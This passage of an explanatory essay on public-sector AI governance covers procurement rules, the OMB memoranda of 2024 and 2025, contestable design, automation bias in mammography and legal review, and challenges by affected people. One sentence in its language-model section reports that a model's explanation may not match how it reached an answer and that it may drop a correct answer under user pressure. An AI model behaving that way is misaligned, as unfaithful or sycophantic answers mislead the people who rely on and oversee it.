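The exemption for contracts removes the duty to invite comments on a rule, but review for arbitrariness is a separate part of the act. Mulligan and Bamberger say agencies can satisfy that review through other procedures. A shop owner could therefore challenge the reasoning behind a disqualification without challenging the purchase of the software. This argument is plausible, but the main cases they use to draw their line concern parole, food contaminants and fences, and in those cases the agencies had set the numbers themselves. A court might treat a bought system differently, especially if officials say they used it only as advice. The federal act also does not govern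 state courts, so *Loomis* illustrates the problem better than it supports the legal remedy.

Abolishing the exemption might not change much, because a duty to consult on rules does little if nobody recognizes that the software contains one. An official advisory body recommended abolishing the exemption in 1969, and the Agriculture Department voluntarily gave it up from 1971 to 2013. The department was therefore inviting comments on rules about benefits and contracts when it disqualified the East African shops, but Mulligan and Bamberger mention no consultation on the fraud system.

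Added procedure also takes time and money, and federal purchasing is already slow. Mulligan and Bamberger criticize existing case-by-case efforts to bring in expertise as costly and time-consuming, but they do not estimate the cost of their own proposal. Systems that keep learning would make the proposal more expensive, since an agency would have to decide which updates change policy and need another review. Sharing experts and exempting internal systems would help, but a small agency might still give up on a useful product because it could not afford the assessment.

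That would be a real loss if Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are right about the technology. The two scholars of regulation, whose work Mulligan and Bamberger discuss, credit machine learning with "unparalleled accuracy" compared with other statistical methods and human judgment. They imagine agencies using it to automate antitrust reviews or adjust the rules for financial markets in real time. On this view, delay leaves people with worse decisions made by overworked officials. But a program's accuracy depends on what it is asked to predict. It can predict rearrest very well and still be a poor guide to crime, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough. Coglianese and Lehr's case is strongest where everybody agrees on the outcome and can measure it, and in those cases an assessment should also be quick.

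### How cities acquire AI

Mulligan and Bamberger assume that governments mostly get these systems by buying them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 to see how this works in practice. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to develop their own. The researchers also cite a US senator's statement that commercial vendors supplied more than half of federal agencies' AI tools.

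But the cities did not always follow the formal purchasing process. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, describe several ways around it. Employees can buy cheap tools with a government card, use free ones such as ChatGPT, or get software through a university partnership. Vendors add AI features to products a city already has, sometimes without telling anyone. In New Orleans the police used predictive software that the data company Palantir had donated. Because the city paid nothing, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, and important city officials did not know about it.

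The cities in the study tended to be large, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each route is. The interviews do suggest that better contract terms and bidding rules would miss many systems. This problem affects Mulligan and Bamberger's proposal less than its title implies, because if an agency owes the public reasons when a system affects people's rights, it owes them for a donated system too.

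### The federal rules of 2024 and 2025

OMB took a similar approach in M-24-10, its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. It attached the main duties to uses that affect people's rights or safety, regardless of how the agency had obtained the software. When Mulligan described the draft a month earlier, she listed impact assessments, consultation with the people affected, testing in real conditions, independent evaluation and continued monitoring. In M-24-18, a second memorandum issued that autumn, OMB addressed purchasing. It told agencies to involve specialists from different offices and to get from vendors the information they needed for these checks.

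Impact assessments and consultation both resemble proposals in the 2019 article, but others had made similar proposals. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments in 2018, which Mulligan and Bamberger cite. Mulligan called the draft of M-24-10 "groundbreaking policy" but did not claim to have worked on it, and no known source connects her with drafting either memorandum.

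The Biden administration's recruitment of AI specialists also fits the article's advice. Mulligan told the same audience that the government was hiring technical staff through the US Digital Service and other programs. The drive placed specialists in many agencies, whereas the article had emphasized a shared center. That center changed in 2025. In January Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for a cost-cutting campaign, and in March the General Services Administration closed 18F.

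In April 2025 OMB replaced both memoranda, in coordination with OSTP according to the White House (2025). OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the first replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and adopt AI faster. The substance changed less than the tone. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* pointed out that agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories and minimum precautions. They still have to test important systems and assess their impact before using them, and Vought encouraged them to recruit technical staff.

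OMB did drop the distinction between AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. It now uses a single "high-impact" category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An analyst quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* thought agencies would find the single category easier to apply. OMB also dropped the separate duty to assess a system's effects on equity. Vought referred instead to "unlawful discrimination" and asked agencies to consider civil rights in their impact assessments. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt from the minimum precautions, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, as long as the agency publishes a summary of the reasons.

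The second replacement, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It favors American products and, ExecutiveGov reported, directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor. It also bars vendors from using nonpublic government data to train outside AI systems without the agency's consent. Agencies must still involve different offices early in a purchase, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*.

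M-25-21 would probably have covered the food stamp system, because its output was the main basis for disqualifying the shops. The Agriculture Department would have had to test it first, although testers who knew nothing about East African shopping habits could have missed the problem. The rules would not have applied to Wisconsin's courts, since OMB instructs only federal agencies. But one of the testing methods Vought described would have been useful in *Loomis*. An agency that can't see a vendor's code may query the system and study its outputs. Wisconsin could have entered the same record once for a man and once for a woman, and compared the results. This would have shown whether gender changed the score, but it would not have settled whether the score should take gender into account.

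These rules are also weaker than the legal duty that Mulligan and Bamberger wanted. Vought stated that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so people could not sue an agency simply for ignoring it. M-25-22 does not bind contractors directly. JD Supra noted that the government would have to change its acquisition regulations before it could.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum precautions for their high-impact systems, and had to stop using any systems that did not comply. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21 as similar to the Biden guidance but more flexible, leaving more to each agency's discretion. No known source reports that OMB has withdrawn either 2025 memorandum, so both appear to remain in force in late 2026.

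## Contestable design and its limits

A review before purchase can catch some bad design choices, but others become visible only when staff use the software on real cases. An official checking for food stamp fraud might notice that a program keeps flagging innocent shops but have no way to correct it. Contestable design would let that official see the choices built into the program, question its results and change how it behaves during ordinary work. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2020) argues for this approach in professions such as medicine and law.

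They credit Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who proposed contestability as a design goal in 2017 after working on software that assesses psychotherapists. Managers could easily have used its scores to judge therapists crudely. Hirsch's team drew three principles from the experience. Designers should release a system in stages to expert users and use their feedback to improve its accuracy. They should make it legible, so that a therapist can trace a score back to the evidence and dispute the reasoning. They should also let users ask questions and record disagreements, which can expose harm to vulnerable people that no single case would reveal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, count training for users as a fourth principle.

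The therapist in Hirsch's project was both the user of the software and the person it assessed. Mulligan and her co-authors write mainly about professionals who use software to make decisions about other people. Their example is a program that sorts documents for lawyers. In a 2019 draft of *Shaping Our Tools*, the example was software that advises doctors. These professionals know their field, have a duty to exercise their own judgment, and may take the blame when the software fails. Mulligan and her co-authors hope the people affected will have a say too, but they say much less about how.

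### Transparency, explanation and appeal

Suppose a hospital program rates a woman's risk of breast cancer as high. Transparency concerns what the hospital or the developer discloses, such as the program's existence, data and method. US law already requires some disclosure. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce new systems of personal records, and the Freedom of Information Act lets people ask for the rules an agency applies. But a machine-learning system may be so complex that a doctor with all its code and data still could not tell why it gave the woman a high rating.

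An explanation deals with the rating itself. Mulligan and colleagues rely on Tim Miller's review of more than 200 social science articles, which found that people explain things by picking out a few causes and comparing what happened with an alternative. The doctor wants to know why the program gave a rating of "high" rather than "medium", and a list of all 500 factors it used would not help. But even a good explanation is usually a fixed message, so a doctor who disagrees with it can only ignore the program or complain to someone.

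A right of appeal provides a way to pursue that complaint. But an appeal happens after the decision and outside the program, so it may correct one patient's record without stopping the program from repeating the mistake.

With a contestable program, the doctor could change an input to see whether the rating changes, or record that an old surgical scar explains a shadow on the image. Developers could use such corrections to improve the model. This requires some transparency and explanation, because nobody can dispute a choice they can't see. Contestability and explanation are also less distinct than the chapter suggests, since it cites research on explanations that users can query.

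Congress has also encouraged doctors to keep using their own judgment by exempting some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them.

### Requirements for government systems

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger set three requirements for systems that government staff use. First, a system should expose the values built into it. HunchLab, a program that predicts where crime will occur, lets each community weigh the seriousness of different offenses, such as murder and burglary. Mulligan and Bamberger want staff to make such choices when they set a system up, instead of accepting a default. They also want the confidence threshold in Amazon's face-matching service to be prominent and easy for staff to change.

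An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. A police department searches a database of arrest photographs for 1,000 unknown people, and 400 of them are in it. At a threshold of 80 percent, the tool misses 40 of the 400 and wrongly matches 140 of the other 600 to somebody in the database. At 99 percent, it misses 120 but makes only 5 false matches.

Raising the threshold therefore prevents 135 false matches and causes 80 more missed identifications. The department should raise it unless a missed identification is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false match. Detectives looking for a kidnapped child might think it is, provided they check every match by other means, but officers who arrest people based on a match should not. A default setting applies one such judgment to all of them, and nobody is told.

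The second requirement is that the design keep staff engaged. Mulligan and Bamberger expect agency staff to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, unless designers work against it. One technique, developed for aviation, is to hand an automated task back to a person for a while, which improves their attention afterwards. Another is to show users how uncertain the system's output is. In a study of apps that predict bus arrivals, some riders said seeing the uncertainty would make them feel more responsible for missing a bus, because they could no longer just blame the app.

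Third, the design should encourage argument about social and political values. For example, people may change their minds about which measure of fairness suits a particular decision, and Mulligan and Bamberger want the agency to be able to revisit the choice.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with their demand that agencies make policy openly. If each detective sets the threshold, two people whose photographs are equally clear may get different treatment, and a detective who badly wants a lead may choose the lower setting. It seems better for the department to choose the threshold publicly and for staff to see it, report problems and depart from it only within limits.

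### Evidence from breast screening

Mulligan and Bamberger's main evidence on attention comes from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They write that radiologists examine marked films closely and catch many false alarms, but seldom inspect films the software treats as normal, and so overlook nearly all the cancers it misses. The study they cite measured only how often people found cancers, so it cannot show how well people caught false alarms. An earlier experiment by the same research team fits their description better.

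In that experiment, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 trained readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The readers saw the software's marks and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software.

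| Type of case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, not marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, wrongly marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, not marked | 94% | 88% |

The readers dismissed most of the false marks. But when the software left a cancer unmarked, readers using it were less than half as likely to recall the woman for further tests as readers working alone. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them, the recall rate was still 33 percent with the software and 54 percent without it. "Nearly all" is therefore too strong, and many of the missed cancers were hard to find with or without the software.

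The effect may be much larger or smaller in ordinary clinics. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, and they did not tell the readers, who knew the software from an earlier trial as a sensitive tool. They also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results.

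Some readers did not notice that the software had become much worse. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. This is a problem for contestable design, because users are unlikely to contest a failure that they see as an improvement.

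Mulligan and Bamberger cite *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), which reanalyzed the earlier trial. In that trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases with and without the software, and there was no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that, with the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers caught fewer of the 15 hardest, a loss of 14.5 points.

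Here the researchers compared each reader's performance with and without the software, which is a better design, but the second result rests on six people and 15 cancers. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They identified the best readers by their scores without the software, so some of those readers may have been lucky the first time, although the researchers doubted that this explained much. The result is a good reason to check whether experts lose accuracy when they get help, but it is weak evidence of how much they lose.

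All this software is old. Inside Precision Medicine reported that researchers in Germany and the Netherlands later tested radiologists with newer AI support and found that automation bias can still make their readings less accurate.

Giving users more information does not reliably solve the problem. Mulligan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations improved decisions in some studies and worsened them in others. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a 2024 experiment in which people who learned how accurate an AI was did worse at detecting cancer because they relied on it too much. Telling users how uncertain a system is about a particular case might work better than telling them its overall accuracy, but designers would have to test that for each task.

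### Lawyers and document review

Lawyers ought to be ideal users of contestable software, because they argue for a living and are professionally accountable for their work. In US litigation, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which may number in the millions. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and sorts the rest. A 2012 RAND study found that this could cut the cost by up to 70 percent.

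Mulligan and Daniel Kluttz found a pattern like the one in breast screening. Lawyers concentrated on checking the documents that the software had marked as relevant and paid less attention to those it had rejected. The other side should have received any document that was wrongly rejected, and may never learn about it.

For *Who needs imagination?* (2021), Lurie and Mulligan interviewed 20 US legal professionals who designed, bought or used these programs, and watched 15 hours of training videos. They found little curiosity about how the software worked. A senior partner described colleagues' attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." About three-quarters of the market leader's main training video explained how to navigate the screens, and little of it covered how the program reached its results or where it might fail.

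Lurie and Mulligan give several reasons. Law firms leave technical questions to a new class of specialists. Clients want lower costs and sometimes choose the software themselves, so a lawyer gains little by looking for faults in it. Court rules and agreements between the parties also protect lawyers from many of the consequences when the software fails.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the researchers did not measure how many documents the lawyers missed. But the finding is a serious problem for contestable design, because the software already had some of the features such design calls for. The lawyers supplied the examples the program learned from and could look at its decision on any document. Lurie and Mulligan suggest that this control may even have made the lawyers less curious, by giving them the impression that they understood the program. Employers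 who want staff to question software probably have to give them time and a reason to do so, such as a rule that they check a random sample of rejected documents.

Mulligan and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". They mention tools that could be part of it, including Google's What-If Tool, which lets people alter data and compare models, but they do not test whether such tools help professionals make better decisions.

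### The people affected by decisions

People who lose a benefit or a job usually never see the software. Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about proposed AI ethics principles, which included contestability. The contributors disagreed about what the word meant, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals, who would use the same processes as for challenging human decisions. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they are limited evidence of what the people most at risk would want. Still, protecting individuals in this way is a different idea from Mulligan's. A caseworker's ability to adjust a program helps a claimant only if the caseworker takes the claimant's side.

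In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that claimants need evidence more than explanations. A woman refused a loan because of her "insufficient credit history" may understand the reason but be unable to check it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none.

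These figures do not show that access to evidence causes claimants to win. People with strong claims and good lawyers are more likely both to sue and to obtain documents, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also did all the classifying alone and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, a test that stronger cases are more likely to meet. Six cases against online platforms failed even though the claimants had full access, because US law shields platforms from liability.

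Stewart proposes that people affected by a decision should be able to submit altered information and see whether the result changes. The loan applicant could find out whether two more years of credit history would have been enough. This would give her something like the doctor's ability to question a program. A fraudster could use the same tests to learn how to avoid detection, so in high-risk areas Stewart would let only licensed representatives run them.

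Organizations often resist challenges even when the evidence is good. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes in which organizations denied responsibility, played down the harm, claimed that their formulas were trade secrets, or promised changes and then delayed them. When people in Idaho challenged the state's formula for Medicaid budgets, the state claimed it was a trade secret. They argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their care, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The dispute has lasted fourteen years, and the state has still not fully replaced it.

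Other disputes ended quickly. British students forced the government to abandon an algorithm for awarding school grades in 2020, the same year it was introduced. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government had another way to award grades. Opponents of facial recognition in the São Paulo metro also had public support, but the authorities had already invested in the system and defended it as necessary for safety. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, many of them prominent, so their cases can show how organizations respond but not how often challenges succeed.

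Contestable design depends on an organization wanting to hear disagreement. It could have helped in Idaho if the state had wanted caseworkers to correct the budgets, but a state that defends its formula in court for years is unlikely to buy software designed to help caseworkers dispute it. The design could also make it easier to blame staff. After a false facial recognition match in Detroit led police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. That defense would have sounded stronger if the software had been designed to encourage officers to question the match. Mulligan and colleagues see an advantage in making responsibilities clear from the start, as contestable design can do, but holding staff responsible is fair only if they have the time and authority to act on their doubts.

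### Language models and agents

The tools described in 2020 suit programs that choose among a few fixed answers, such as high, medium or low risk. One of them, LIME, makes many small alterations to an input and records how the answer changes, to show which facts mattered most. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write open-ended text, so it is harder to say what counts as a changed answer.

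Language models are easier to contest in one respect, because a user can object in ordinary words. But a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, and the model may drop a correct answer because the user insists. A caseworker would learn more by changing one fact in a file, such as the claimant's name, and running the request several times with each version.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, raise the problem of attention again. A person who has to approve hundreds of steps will probably start approving them without reading. It makes more sense to ask for approval only before steps that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, such as sending a letter that stops a benefit. Someone must decide which steps those are, and staff should be able to see and question that decision, as with the face-matching threshold.

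### Human review in federal policy

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights focused on people affected by a decision. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly fix a mistake. These protections leave the software unchanged, whereas contestable design tries to improve it through use. The two complement each other reasonably well, because a successful appeal can show staff what to correct.

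In M-24-10, OMB required agencies to do much of this. When an AI system affected people's rights, the agency had to notify them of decisions against them and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out. The opt-out did not cover AI used solely to detect or investigate fraud, so it would not have helped the East African shopkeepers. An agency could also refuse an opt-out by showing that a human alternative would be less fair. OMB came closest to addressing Mulligan's concern with professional users when it told agencies to train the operators of these systems and counter automation bias.

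M-25-21, the 2025 replacement, kept operator training and human oversight for high-impact AI. Agencies must still offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But the memorandum dropped the opt-out and the separate duty to notify people from the minimum precautions. Someone who doesn't know that AI influenced a decision has little reason to challenge the AI. Neither memorandum requires software that lets staff adjust its settings or record their disagreements, so an agency that wants those features has to ask for them when it buys or builds the system.
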